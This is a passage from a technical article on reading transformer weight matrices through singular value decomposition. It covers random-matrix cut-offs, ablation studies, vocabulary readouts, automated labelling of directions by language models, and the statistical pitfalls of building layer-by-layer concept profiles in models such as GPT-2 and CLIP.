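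Other models may not follow that trend. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) examined the attention matrices of 11 models and found that the outliers' share of the squared singular values falls from early layers to late ones. But their cut-off is very low. They estimate the noise by dividing the median squared singular value by 1 + m/n. With the standard formula for the upper limit, this estimate would flag about 31 per cent of the singular values of a purely random square matrix as outliers, and those values would hold about 72 per cent of the squared total. For LLaMA-2-7B, they report 34 to 37 per cent of the values and 79 to 88 per cent of the squared total. The low cut-off may also explain why they count 1,490 outliers per layer in the attention output matrix of LLaMA-3-8B, while Staats and colleagues found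 the same matrix close to random in Llama-3.1-8B.

The overlap concerns input directions, so it may not carry over to a profile of what the layer writes, which uses output directions. A random-looking attention output matrix also does not imply random OV matrices, because the value matrix can contribute learned structure to the product.

### Removing groups of singular values

Staats and colleagues next tested whether the model depends on the outlying directions. They sorted the singular values of each matrix by size into ten equal groups, or deciles, and set one decile to zero in every matrix of a given type. In Pythia, they measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on a collection of books. Removing the largest decile raised perplexity sharply for every matrix type. For query, key and value matrices, the rise shrank steadily as the removed values got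 smaller, and for attention output only the largest few values mattered much. But for MLP-in and MLP-out, removing the smallest decile, about 102 directions per matrix, raised perplexity more than removing deciles from the middle.

A small singular value can matter if the inputs along its direction are large. A singular value of 0.3 acting on an input component of 20 writes 6, as much as a singular value of 3 acting on a component of 2. Staats and colleagues suggest that training also shrinks some singular values to reduce the weight of their directions relative to others. So a direction with a small singular value and a legal readout might be one that training has suppressed, and it could be a mistake to count it as a place where the layer writes legal vocabulary.

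Experiments with BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, compared removing singular values before and after fine-tuning. Removing the smallest decile of singular values before fine-tuning kept accuracy within the variation between five training runs, but removing it afterwards sharply reduced accuracy. Removing the largest decile brought accuracy close to guessing in both cases. According to the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, the smallest decile can be the third most influential of the ten after fine-tuning. This might explain why earlier studies found small singular values essential in fine-tuned models, while layer-selective rank reduction improves models by deleting them without further training.

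Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values. The comparison doesn't establish that, because only the model fine-tuned after the removal has a chance to repair the damage. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a project page on DistilBERT (a smaller relative of BERT), reports that the smallest values are critical early in fine-tuning and matter less as it continues.

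Whether a direction appears learned also depends on the test. In BERT's key matrices, some directions with small singular values failed the test for randomness, yet removing them hurt performance only on a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and not on BoolQ. Fine-tuning left BERT's singular values nearly unchanged, so comparing them with the random range would not have shown its effect.

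Removing part of a weight matrix can damage a network even if that part was never learned. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, one of them with its first two layers frozen at their random starting weights. The ordinary network reached 53.5 per cent accuracy and the frozen one 46 per cent. When the researchers removed singular values amounting to 80 per cent of the total in those two layers, the ordinary network still scored 50 per cent. The frozen one fell to chance, because its later layers had learned to rely on details of the random matrices.

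Dewage and colleagues removed larger sets of singular values from attention matrices. Zeroing all 112,458 outliers in Mistral-7B cut its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 62.7 to 26.9 per cent, where guessing gives 25. This collapse is unsurprising, since the outliers are about a third of the singular values in those matrices and make up most of their squared total. In LLaMA-2-7B, removing as many below-threshold values as there were outliers lowered MMLU from 45.8 to 32.9 per cent. This is a weak control, because removing the same number of small values takes away much less of the matrix, but it shows that the supposed noise affected performance. The drop was larger in LLaMA-3-8B, where removing only 7,013 below-threshold values from the value matrices cut MMLU from 66.0 to 25.4 per cent.

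### Choosing a cut-off

Keeping only the top 30 or 50 directions of each layer would miss those with the smallest singular values. In Pythia's MLP matrices, some of these directions match the data, and removing them makes the model worse. Some of the missed directions may have a function without representing a nameable concept. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) finds that the directions with the smallest singular values in the embedding and unembedding matrices drive attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. These directions hardly affect token scores, so a vocabulary readout is poorly suited to finding them. Activations pose a similar problem, since a concept can lie along a direction with little variance.

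Instead of keeping a fixed number of directions, people commonly keep enough to reach a chosen share of the total squared singular values, or only those whose singular values fall outside the random range. These rules can give very different counts. The next table applies them to the random 4,096 × 1,024 matrix and to the copy with 20 singular values increased to 10, using the correct σ of 0.02.

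| Cut-off | Directions kept, random matrix | Directions kept, 20 values raised to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Half of the squared singular values | about 310 | 19 |
| Outside the random range | 0 | 20 |

Keeping the top 40 directions in every layer gives each layer the same number of chances to match a concept, so the number of matches is easy to compare across layers. But this rule keeps 20 noise directions from the altered matrix, and in a layer with 200 learned directions it would drop 160 of them. The noise directions it keeps are also unstable, because the top 40 singular values of the random matrix are close together, between 1.80 and 1.92.

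Keeping enough directions to reach a fixed share of the total squared singular values is worse for a profile, because this rule keeps the most directions from the layers with the least concentrated structure. A layer that had learned almost nothing could contribute over 300 directions, and even if only a small fraction of them were labeled legal by chance, the profile would show a peak at that layer. The rule is better suited to compression, where the aim is to reproduce the matrix, than to counting concepts.

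Selecting directions whose singular values fall outside the random range comes closest to identifying those that training has shaped, but the number selected varies by layer. If layer 2 has 50 outliers and layer 20 has 200, and a tenth in each layer relate to legal vocabulary, the profile would show 5 legal directions in layer 2 and 20 in layer 20, even though the share is the same. Plotting the share next to the count makes this visible. Large and small outliers need separate plots, because a small singular value may mark something the layer suppresses.

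No single cut-off is reliable enough to use alone, so it is better to plot the profile at several. If legal directions peak in layers 15 to 20 whether the list contains the top 20 directions, the top 80 or only the outliers, the cut-off probably did not create the peak. If the peak appears only when the list extends well into the random range, the extra labels may be chance results of interpreting noise.

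## Reading and labelling each direction

A direction that passes the cut-off is a list of numbers (1,024 in GPT-2 medium). To label it, a researcher turns the numbers into words and then judges whether the words share a concept. Mistakes at either step can distort a layer profile, especially if they are more common in some layers than in others.

### The vocabulary readout

To get the vocabulary readout of a direction u, a researcher sorts the tokens by their scores in W_U u, where W_U is the unembedding matrix, and records perhaps 15 tokens from each end.

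A token whose row in W_U is w gets the score w·u, which equals the length of w times the cosine of the angle between w and u. A token with a long row can therefore score highly even if its row points in a different direction from u. In an invented two-dimensional example, let u be (0.6, 0.8), and let the rows be (0.9, 1.6) for "court", (1.0, 1.5) for "judge" and (3.0, 1.0) for "the". The scores are 1.82, 1.80 and 2.60, so "the" ranks first. The cosines are 0.99, 1.00 and 0.82, which would rank it last. The raw score is the right choice for finding which tokens the model becomes more likely to produce when a layer writes u, while the cosine is better for finding tokens whose rows point the same way as u. Either works for a profile if every layer uses the same one.

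Real readouts contain many word fragments. The table shows parts of six 15-token lists that Millidge and Black used as worked examples for an automated labeller, with the verdicts they supplied.

| Some of the tokens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Pupp, kitten, puppies, veterinarian, Cat | animals |
| the, and, a, in, of | prepositions |
| lost, vanished, forgotten, hopeless, fallen | verbs |
| past, oats, blem, coins, enson | no shared meaning |
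| otal, olute, complete, all, unconditional | no shared meaning |
| balloons, feather, flying, Wings, FAA | no shared meaning |

Some of these verdicts are doubtful. "Otal" and "olute" look like the ends of "total" and "absolute", so their list has a fairly clear theme of completeness. The balloon list is mostly about flight (the FAA is the American aviation regulator). "Hopeless" isn't a verb, and its list is more about loss than grammar.

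It helps to read all the directions of an attention head together. Millidge and Black found that a head often covered one broad subject, with a different part of it in each direction. In layer 19 of GPT-2 medium, one head had directions for lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriage. In layer 22, another had directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. But a neighbouring head in layer 22 mixed cold weather, rain, killing and dogs, and another head had some directions for punctuation patterns and some that Millidge and Black couldn't interpret. MLP matrices had no overall subject, though their individual directions were often just as clear.

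Leading directions usually sort tokens by frequency, so a profile of concepts should leave them out or label them separately. In one head's list of rare tokens, a reader noticed "GoldMagikarp" and "Skydragon", which researchers later identified as glitch tokens. Such tokens are so rare in training text that they can make a model behave erratically.

The unembedding itself can also push certain words to the top of a list. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied SVD to the unembeddings of three language models, without decomposing any of their layers. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the leading direction gave common words and punctuation. In Gemma-2-2B, it gave English words spelled with the long s of old printed books, such as "itſelf" and "Houſe". If the unembedding has singular values t, input directions b and output directions a, the readout of u is

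W_U u = t₁(b₁·u)a₁ + t₂(b₂·u)a₂ + …

so it gives extra weight to whatever part of u lies along the unembedding's own leading directions. Gemma's two largest singular values are about 410 and 107. A component of 0.2 along b₁ therefore affects the scores as much as a component of 0.76 along b₂. Some of that effect may raise all tokens equally, which wouldn't change their order. The rest could put archaic spellings into the readouts of directions that have little to do with old books.

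The two ends of a direction can be opposites, as with the fire and ice direction in GPT-2 medium. Only the fire end matches a profile of "fire", but both ends match a profile of "temperature". Counting both would give this direction twice the weight of one with the whole subject at a single end, so it is simplest to label the ends separately and count each direction at most once per profile.

### The control with random matrices

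When Millidge and Black applied the readout to random Gaussian matrices, they found no semantic structure. This is good evidence that the readout alone does not produce the clear lists seen with trained matrices. However, they do not report how many random lists they read or whether they knew which lists were random.

Even lists from random directions probably contain a few apparent themes. Suppose the rows for "dog" and "dogs" have a cosine similarity of 0.7, and a random direction scores "dog" four standard deviations above the average token. If scores follow a bell curve, "dogs" will on average score 2.8 standard deviations above. It then has about a 19 per cent chance of making the top 15, compared with 0.03 per cent for an unrelated token. Some random lists will therefore contain several forms of one word, which a generous reader might call a theme. The labeller's false-positive rate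 is thus above zero and can only be determined by measurement.

A reader of the 2022 post raised a different objection, based on latent semantic analysis. This old technique for searching documents applies SVD to a table of how often each word appears in each document, and its directions often have readable themes too. Coherent word lists might therefore show only that a matrix encodes which words tend to occur together. That would still support the claim that a layer can write legal vocabulary, but not that it processes legal ideas in some deeper way.

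### Starting from the concept

Another approach is to choose a concept first and search for directions that match it. Millidge and Black converted a set of query words into a vector in the residual stream, computed its cosine similarity with every singular direction, and counted a similarity above 0.15 as a match. When they searched for words about fire, the method found the fire direction they already knew about and also returned ice and rain with strongly negative similarities.

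The cosine threshold of 0.15 would exclude most coincidental matches if the directions were random. For two random directions in 1,024 dimensions, a cosine of 0.15 is 4.8 standard deviations from zero, so a query would match on average about 0.04 of the 24,576 output directions in GPT-2 medium's OV matrices by chance. But real token vectors are not random, and if they share a common component, a direction near that component could match almost any query. Running queries made of unrelated words would show how often this happens.

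Millidge and Black also used the top tokens of a direction as the query for that same direction, and the similarity was only about 0.5. A vector with a cosine of 0.5 to a direction accounts for a quarter of its squared length, so the top tokens leave most of the direction undescribed, at least with this way of turning words into vectors. Millidge and Black got better results from the pseudoinverse of the unembedding, which approximately reverses the readout, than from the model's input embedding matrix. They could not explain the remaining loss.

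For OV matrices, a readout can also use the input and output sides together. Feldhus and Kopf's (2025) survey of automated labelling, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, describes MAPS, a framework that projects a head's weights into the vocabulary to get a table mapping input tokens to output tokens. MAPS then measures how strongly the table follows a relation chosen in advance, such as country to capital. It would suit a profile of relations better than a profile of topics.

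### Scoring a list by its geometry

Miyashita proposed the Vocabulary Cluster Score (VCS) as a measure of how tightly the tokens in a list belong together. It is the average cosine similarity between the unembedding rows of the top k tokens, taken over all pairs:

VCS = 2/(k(k − 1)) × Σ cos(w_a, w_b), summed over pairs a < b

With k = 20, the score averages 190 pairwise similarities. It comes from topic modelling, where researchers use averages like this to judge whether a set of words forms a coherent topic. Computing the score doesn't require a human reader, but a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the tokens share a meaning. The table gives examples from Miyashita, where rank 1 is the leading direction.

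| Model | Rank | Top tokens | VCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | itſelf, Houſe, Monſieur | 0.90 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | closing brackets and semicolons from code | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | Ironically, needlessly, inevitably | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | Korean characters | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | _m, _k, _g | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16 | pizzas, tacos, buses | 0.17 |

The Korean characters have little in common except their script. Three other directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from Alibaba, also consist mainly of Korean characters and score between 0.62 and 0.66. In Gemma, brackets score almost three times as high as a list of adverbs that express a writer's judgement, although the adverbs are much closer to what people mean by a concept. A profile that counted high-VCS directions would therefore partly reflect scripts, spelling and punctuation. Miyashita acknowledges that the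 score cannot distinguish these from meaning and recommends reading the tokens as well.

Comparing VCS between models is also risky, because a component shared by all rows of an unembedding can raise the score of any set of tokens. If every row has a cosine of 0.5 with one shared direction and the rows are otherwise unrelated, any set of tokens will score 0.25. The average VCS over the top 30 directions is 0.39 for Gemma and 0.14 for GPT-OSS, but without scores for randomly chosen tokens, it is unclear how much of that gap comes from a shared component. The published score for the leading direction of GPT-OSS also differs between the main text (0.30) and the appendix (0.41). The analysis covers only one end of each direction.

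Counting labels can also mislead when several directions share the same top tokens. In Gemma, the long-s words fill the top 15 of three directions, at ranks 1, 5 and 6. Each direction gives a score to each of 256,000 tokens, and the three lists of scores are perpendicular, but perpendicular lists can still have the same few tokens at the top. A simple count would record three directions for archaic English and miss the differences between them, which lie further down the lists.

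### Describing a direction as a sum of concepts

A list of nearest words can also miss part of a direction's meaning. *From Weights to Concepts* gives the example of a direction for "a red apple". Labelling it with only the nearest word, such as "red" or "apple", loses half the meaning. Using the nearest five words may not help, because all five could be shades of red.

The paper's method, SITH, describes a direction as a weighted sum of a few named concepts. It applies to CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text that both produce vectors in a shared space. SITH projects an output direction from an attention head in the image encoder into this space and compares it with the vectors of about 1.35 million words and phrases from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space, so before comparing them, SITH subtracts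 the average image vector from the direction and the average phrase vector from each phrase's vector. The average image vector comes from a large set of captioned images, although the paper calls the method data-free.

An algorithm called COMP chooses the concepts one at a time. It starts with the phrase closest to the direction. At each later step it takes the residual r, the part of the direction not yet explained, and selects the phrase g with the highest value of

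r·g + λ × (average similarity of g to the phrases already chosen)

COMP then refits all the weights, keeping them non-negative, and repeats until it has K phrases. If λ is zero, COMP reduces to non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm whose only objective is to reconstruct the direction.

An invented example shows what λ does. The direction is (0.8, 0.6), with "red" at (1, 0), "apple" at (0, 1) and "crimson" at about (0.98, −0.20). "Red" is closest, with a similarity of 0.8, followed by "crimson" at 0.66 and "apple" at 0.6, so a list of the two nearest words would leave out "apple". COMP selects "red" first, which leaves the residual (0, 0.6). With λ = 0.3, "apple" then scores 0.6 and "crimson" scores −0.12 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.17, so COMP selects "apple" and reconstructs the direction exactly. With λ = 0.8, "crimson" scores 0.66 and COMP selects it instead, which makes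 the label more coherent but leaves out "apple".

The main evaluation covered the last four layers of a 24-layer CLIP model, which together have 4,096 output directions. Fidelity was the cosine between the original direction and its reconstruction, and GPT-5-mini rated the coherence of each set of phrases from 1 to 5. Lists of the nearest phrases were coherent but reconstructed the directions poorly, even with 50 phrases. Matching pursuit reconstructed them well but often chose unrelated phrases, even when it chose only five. COMP scored between the two on both measures, which the paper describes as the best balance. Both scores rose towards the last layer, partly because the projection into the shared space fits late layers better.

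With K = 5 and λ = 0.3, the leading direction of one head in the last layer received the phrases "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". Other sets need more interpretation. In a larger CLIP model, the phrases for a direction that the paper summarises as indigo purple include "facebooks", presumably because Facebook's logo is blue. A judge that doesn't make this connection would rate the set as less coherent than it is.

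The researchers ran two further checks. In the first, they replaced the directions in the last layer with their reconstructions, which hardly changed the model's accuracy at classifying images. In the second, they found the images closest to each direction and had a model that can read images judge whether those images matched the phrases. Agreement was high, particularly in the last layer. However, they told the judge to be imaginative and allowed symbolic and metaphorical connections, and two matching images out of four were enough for full marks.

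The coherence ratings are weak evidence that the directions are coherent, because COMP selects phrases that resemble one another. A direction that mixes red with apples can receive a label that is only about red. Any profile built with COMP should therefore report each label with its fidelity. A mixed set of phrases from plain matching pursuit may describe the direction more accurately, even though it is harder to read.

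Fidelity should also be compared with a baseline from random directions, because with 1.35 million phrases to choose from, some could partly match any direction by chance. If the phrases were spread randomly over the 768 dimensions of the shared space, the best match to a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.17, and five phrases combined could reach nearly 0.4. Real phrases are clustered, so the actual baseline may be quite different. The paper compares COMP with other selection methods but not with random directions, and it reports no check of GPT-5-mini's ratings against human ratings.

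### Labelling by hand

Millidge and Black hand-labelled the top 40 input directions of MLP-in in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers. Labelling these 960 directions took about six hours, or 22.5 seconds each. They accepted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its tokens fitted one meaning, or 11 to 12 tokens in a list of 15. They rejected lists that clearly combined two subjects and usually rejected vague ones, which were most common in early layers.

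Their labels recorded only whether a direction had a theme, not which one, so the same rules would work badly for a profile of one concept. A list with eight legal tokens and seven musical ones fails the threshold, but the direction could still write legal vocabulary. For a profile of legal directions, it would be better to record every subject that makes up a substantial part of the list, perhaps a third, and to note that the direction is mixed.

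Hand labelling also quickly becomes impractical as models grow. Millidge and Black estimate that reading 50 directions for every attention head in GPT-2 medium would mean 19,200 directions and about 100 hours of work. For GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 25 heads each, they estimate 60,000 directions and 330 hours, and current models are much larger.

### Labelling with a language model

To cover more directions, Millidge and Black gave the lists to GPT-3. Their prompt presented the task as a verbal aptitude test and gave worked examples before the list to be labelled. GPT-3 had to name what most of the words had in common or state that they had no shared meaning. In a second prompt, they showed it the list with the proposed label and asked whether the label was correct. They applied this to the top 30 directions of both MLP matrices in every layer of GPT-2 small, medium and large, and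 counted a direction as interpretable only if it passed both prompts.

The labels depended heavily on the worked examples. GPT-3 invented themes for meaningless lists when given too many positive examples, and found no theme in any list when given too many negative ones. If an example was about fire, the model tended to find fire in other lists too. Adding one more example sometimes made the results much worse. Sampling several answers and choosing the best didn't help, because the model was just as confident when it was wrong. The checking prompt caught some invented themes but also rejected some sensible ones. Millidge and Black thought the combined procedure still overstated how many directions were interpretable.

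They had no correct answers to measure GPT-3's labels against. Their own labels were debatable, and they sometimes preferred GPT-3's, so they relied on spot checks of familiar lists. As the table of readouts shows, a few of the worked examples were questionable. Those examples could have led GPT-3 to miss themes such as completeness or flight, or to give a part of speech when a better label was available.

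The hand and automated labels also differed on the effect of rank. In the hand labels, the leading direction was uninterpretable, the directions just after it were the clearest, and clarity then declined. With GPT-3, about 70 to 80 per cent of directions were interpretable at every rank up to 30. Millidge and Black call this a major inconsistency. The two sets of labels cover different matrices, models and ranks, which may explain some of it, but the prompt may explain more. Its first worked example gave the label "prepositions" to a list of very common words and punctuation marks. Leading directions typically produce such lists, and the example showed GPT-3 how to label them, whereas the human labellers rejected them as uninterpretable.

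Newer labelling methods share some of these faults. Feldhus and Kopf report that descriptions written by language models still change with the prompt and the choice of model, and are often too broad. Breadth matters for a profile because a direction for contract law might be labelled "formal language" in one layer and "law" in another, which would look like a difference between the layers.

In 2023, Bills and colleagues developed a common test for descriptions of neurons. A second language model receives the description and a passage of text, and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL (0.3 per cent) scored 0.8 or more. A low score may mean that the description is poor, that the neuron has no simple meaning, or that the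 second model predicts badly. A larger share of singular directions than of neurons could score well, but that would have to be measured.

### A protocol for labelling

The first precaution is to shuffle the lists from all layers and remove the layer numbers. Otherwise, a labeller who expects late layers to be more meaningful will tend to judge doubtful lists from those layers as meaningful. An experienced labeller may still recognise lists from early layers, which often contain more fragments and punctuation.

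The shuffled set should also include readouts of random directions. If a labeller finds themes in none of 40 random lists, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 7 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), so a few hundred lists would be better. Random mixtures of each layer's own top 40 directions can serve as a second set of decoys. If these mixtures look as meaningful as the singular directions, the layer may well write legal vocabulary, but SVD has not isolated a legal direction.

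A prediction test can check a label without running the model on text. The labeller sees only the top 15 tokens in the readout. A separate judge then gets the label and 20 more tokens, ten from ranks 16 to 25 of the same readout and ten chosen at random from equally common tokens, and tries to pick out the ten from the readout. Guessing gets half of them right on average. A label for an invented theme should do little better, while an accurate label should do well if the theme continues through those ranks.

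Two people should independently label a sample from every layer. Twenty lists per layer makes 480 for GPT-2 medium, or three hours of work each at Millidge and Black's pace. Raw agreement can be misleading. If both raters accept 80 per cent of lists, they will agree 68 per cent of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

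If these raters agree on 84 per cent of lists, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Once the raters settle their disagreements, their labels can serve as a reference for measuring the automated labeller's mistakes.

Those mistakes should be reported layer by layer. Let p be the true share of directions with a theme, m the share of real themes that the labeller misses, and f the share of meaningless lists that it accepts. The share it reports is

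q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose 40 per cent of directions have a theme in both layer 3 and layer 20, and f is 10 per cent in both. If the labeller misses half the themes in layer 3 because they involve word fragments, but only a tenth of those in layer 20, it will report themes for 26 per cent of directions in layer 3 and 42 per cent in layer 20. The profile would rise steeply even though the true share is the same in both layers. With estimates of m and f for each layer, we can solve the equation for p, but 20 lists per layer give only rough estimates, so neighbouring layers may have to be pooled.

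False positives are a bigger problem for a narrow concept. If 10 of 960 directions are legal, a labeller that finds nine of them and wrongly accepts 2 per cent of the rest will label 28 directions as legal, 19 of them incorrectly. A person should therefore check every direction that the labeller assigns to the concept, which is feasible when there are only a few dozen.

Researchers should publish the token lists with the labels so that others can judge the labels. Miyashita withheld the lists for Qwen2.5-1.5B because some contained offensive vocabulary, but offered them to researchers on request. Until someone else has read them, the claim that those directions are ethically concerning depends on one reader's judgement.

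## Building the layer profile

Once every direction has a label, a researcher can plot a curve across layers by counting the directions with a given label in each layer and dividing that count by a chosen divisor. The choice of divisor can move the curve's peak from one end of the model to the other, even if the labels stay the same.

### Three formulas

Suppose we keep the K leading directions in each layer. For the ith direction in a layer, let aᵢ be 1 if the direction is interpretable and 0 if not, let cᵢ be 1 if it has the label of interest and 0 if not, and let sᵢ be its singular value. These numbers give three profiles:

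- interpretable share = (a₁ + … + a_K)/K
- concept share = (c₁ + … + c_K)/K
- weighted concept share = (s₁²c₁ + … + s_K²c_K)/(s₁² + … + s_K²)

The interpretable share measures how readable a layer is, regardless of concept. The weighted share gives more weight to directions along which the matrix acts strongly. A fourth option is to divide the number of concept directions by the number of interpretable ones instead of by K.

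The table compares two invented layers whose singular values fall as 1/√i.

| | Layer 3 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions kept | 30 | 30 |
| Interpretable | 12 | 27 |
| Legal | 3 | 5 |
| Ranks of the legal directions | 2, 5, 9 | 10, 14, 18, 22, 27 |
| Legal share of all 30 | 10% | 17% |
| Legal share of interpretable directions | 25% | 19% |
| Weighted legal share | 20% | 8% |

Dividing by 30 places legal vocabulary mostly in layer 20, while either of the other shares places it mostly in layer 3. Dividing by the number of interpretable directions partly corrects for layers that are hard to interpret, but the share is unstable when there are few such directions. For example, a layer with two interpretable directions, one of them legal, would score 50 per cent.

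The weighted share depends on very few labels. In the example, a direction at rank 2 counts ten times as much as one at rank 20. The leading direction, which usually reflects only token frequency, has a quarter of the total weight and is best left out of both sums. Directions with small singular values barely count, although Staats and colleagues found learned structure there too. A singular value of 0.3 gets a hundredth of the weight of a value of 3. The weighted share is still useful as a second curve, because a peak that appears in both curves does not depend on a large number of weak directions.

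The profile's shape also depends on K, the number of directions kept per layer. Suppose 80 per cent of directions are interpretable down to rank 20 in an early layer and down to rank 60 in a late one, and none are interpretable beyond those ranks. With K = 20, both layers score 80 per cent and the profile is flat. With K = 60, the early layer drops to 27 per cent while the late layer stays at 80, so the profile rises steeply. In real models, directions also become less interpretable at later ranks, though perhaps not so abruptly. Millidge and Black could interpret MLP directions in GPT-2 medium past rank 50, but most were meaningless to them by about rank 100. Among the top 30 directions of three unembeddings, Miyashita found much higher coherence scores for the leading directions than for the later ones.

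### The GPT-2 profiles

Millidge and Black plotted the share of interpretable directions for the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, which have 12, 24 and 36 layers. They used GPT-3's labels for 4,320 directions, 30 from each MLP matrix.

In all three models the share rises with depth, often from 40 to 50 per cent in the early layers to 80 to 90 per cent in the late ones. The small model reaches about the same level as the large one in fewer layers. GPT-2 medium's MLP-out is an exception, with a share that peaks in the middle layers and then falls, while the share for MLP-in climbs more steadily. The other models show a milder decline in their last layers, and Millidge and Black could not explain any of these declines. When they labelled GPT-2 medium's MLP-in by hand, the share also rose almost without interruption, so the rise in that matrix isn't only a product of GPT-3's labelling.

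Each point on these curves comes from only 30 yes-or-no labels. If every direction in a layer had an 80 per cent chance of being interpretable, the layer's share would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or about 7 percentage points. The difference between two such layers would have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so a gap of less than 20 points between neighbouring layers is weak evidence of a real difference. The overall rise of about 40 points is much larger and recurs across models.

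Smaller bumps are less reliable. A reader of the 2022 post suggested comparing the models by relative depth, since layer 12 is the end of GPT-2 small but a third of the way through GPT-2 large. The reader thought that, on this scale, each model's profile rose and dipped once in the first half and once in the second. One of the post's authors thought the early dip was probably noise and was unsure about the later one.

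Part of the overall rise may come from the vocabulary readout, which tends to describe late layers more accurately than early ones. In *DV-Lens*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a readout that includes the average effect of the later layers. They compared the tokens at the two ends of its lists with those whose scores changed most when they nudged the model. In the earliest layers they sampled, 21 per cent of the listed tokens matched, compared with 67 per cent in the latest.

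### Tracing a query through the layers

Someone who already knows which concept to look for does not need to label every direction. Millidge and Black search with query words instead, a method they call SVD tracing. They convert the words into a vector q in the residual stream. Counting the directions in each layer whose cosine with q exceeds 0.15 gives a profile without a labeller.

The cosine threshold of 0.15 is specific to GPT-2 medium, where it is 4.8 times the standard deviation of random cosines, 0.031. That standard deviation is about 1/√n in n dimensions, so the same threshold is 4.2 standard deviations in GPT-2 small (768 dimensions) and 7.2 in Gemma-2-2B (2,304 dimensions). A threshold set in standard deviations is therefore better for comparing models than a fixed cosine.

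Even a query built from a direction's own top tokens has a cosine of only about 0.5 with that direction. The useful scale therefore runs from about 0.03 (noise) to about 0.5, and a direction that is only partly about the concept could easily fall below 0.15. If these cosines are lower in early layers, a fixed threshold will miss more real matches there. Researchers can check this by querying directions from every layer with their own top tokens.

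Counting matches also makes the profile sensitive to mixing between directions with nearly equal singular values. Suppose q has a cosine of 0.20 with one direction and 0 with its neighbour. If a small change to the matrix turns the pair by 45 degrees, both cosines become 0.14 and the match disappears. Adding up squared cosines avoids this:

P = (q·u₁)² + (q·u₂)² + … + (q·u_K)²

Here q has length 1, and P is the share of its squared length that lies in the span of the layer's top K directions. In the example, P is 0.04 both before and after the turn. For a random q, P would average K/1,024, or 3.9 per cent with 40 directions. The squared cosines for one matrix cannot sum to more than 1, so at most 44 of its directions can pass the 0.15 threshold for a given query.

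If we weight the squared cosines by squared singular values and include every direction, the sum simplifies. For MLP-out, with weight matrix W,

(s₁²(q·u₁)² + s₂²(q·u₂)² + …)/(s₁² + s₂² + …) = |Wᵀq|²/|W|²

where |W|² is the sum of the squared entries. The right-hand side needs no SVD. A researcher who only wants to know how strongly each layer can write along one chosen direction can therefore skip the decomposition. SVD is useful for finding directions that nobody has thought to ask about.

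### A profile of agents in GPT-2 medium

*Discovering Agency Features as Latent Space Directions in LLMs via SVD* (2023) applied the method to one concept. It is an anonymous, unreviewed entry to the Agency Challenge, a hackathon run by the AI safety organisation Apart Research. The team did most of the work in two days, and the GPT-4 queries for the final results cost $4.90.

The team wanted to know whether GPT-2 medium has components associated with agency, which they defined as an entity's capacity to affect its environment. They took the top 30 input directions of MLP-in from each of the 24 layers, 720 in all, and had GPT-4 identify the agents among each direction's top 15 tokens. Because agency in this sense is hard to judge from a list of words, the prompt treated an agent as a living being. The profile shows what the layers respond to rather than what they write, since it uses only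 input directions.

A direction counted as an agent direction if at least 30 per cent of its 15 tokens, meaning 5 or more, named agents. The team chose a low threshold because MLP directions often mix several concepts. They also counted directions that fell below the threshold but seemed on manual inspection to concern agency. The 2022 study had labelled 618 of the 720 directions "interpretable", and 78 of these qualified as agent directions.

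The table shows some of the tokens in the report's six examples, along with GPT-3's labels from the 2022 study. The last column is the number of tokens that name people, given as a range where some are doubtful.

| Layer, direction | Some of the tokens | GPT-3's label | Tokens naming people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 9 | philosopher, writer, builder, agenda | someone who creates something | 9 |
| 12, 14 | consultation, parents, planners, workshops | planning | 3 |
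| 13, 3 | clown, humiliated, terror, bullies | conflict | 5–6 |
| 18, 9 | retaliate, defeat, attackers, teammates | verbs | 3–6 |
| 18, 15 | neighbors, panic, protesters, billions | numbers | 4–5 |
| 20, 20 | operatives, machine, engineers, systems | technology | 6 |

The layer 12 list has only three clear agents, so it must have qualified through a manual exception or a generous count by GPT-4. Only the layer 3 list is mainly about people, while the others concern subjects that involve people. The team acknowledges this problem, noting that a direction about health could have "doctor" and "nurse" among its top tokens without being about agents. They warn that GPT-4 may have produced many false positives and false negatives. They suggest that the layer 13 list may indicate that the model understands that bullies cause terror, but say they have no evidence of causation. The list shows only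 that these words score highly on the same direction.

Words for living beings are also common enough to reach a 30 per cent threshold by accident. If one vocabulary token in ten names a living being, a list of 15 unrelated tokens has a 1.3 per cent chance of containing at least five. If the proportion is 15 per cent, the chance rises to 6 per cent. The proportion in GPT-2's vocabulary is unknown. The chance is probably higher for real lists, because their tokens resemble one another and words for living beings tend to appear together.

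The team plotted the results by layer under the title "Fraction of Interpretable Directions Corresponding to Agents by Layer", but they explain in the text that they divided each count by all 30 directions in the layer. Over the whole model, this lowers the share from 12.6 per cent to 10.8 per cent. The difference could be much larger in a single layer. A layer with 15 interpretable directions, 3 of which correspond to agents, would appear on the plot as 10 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

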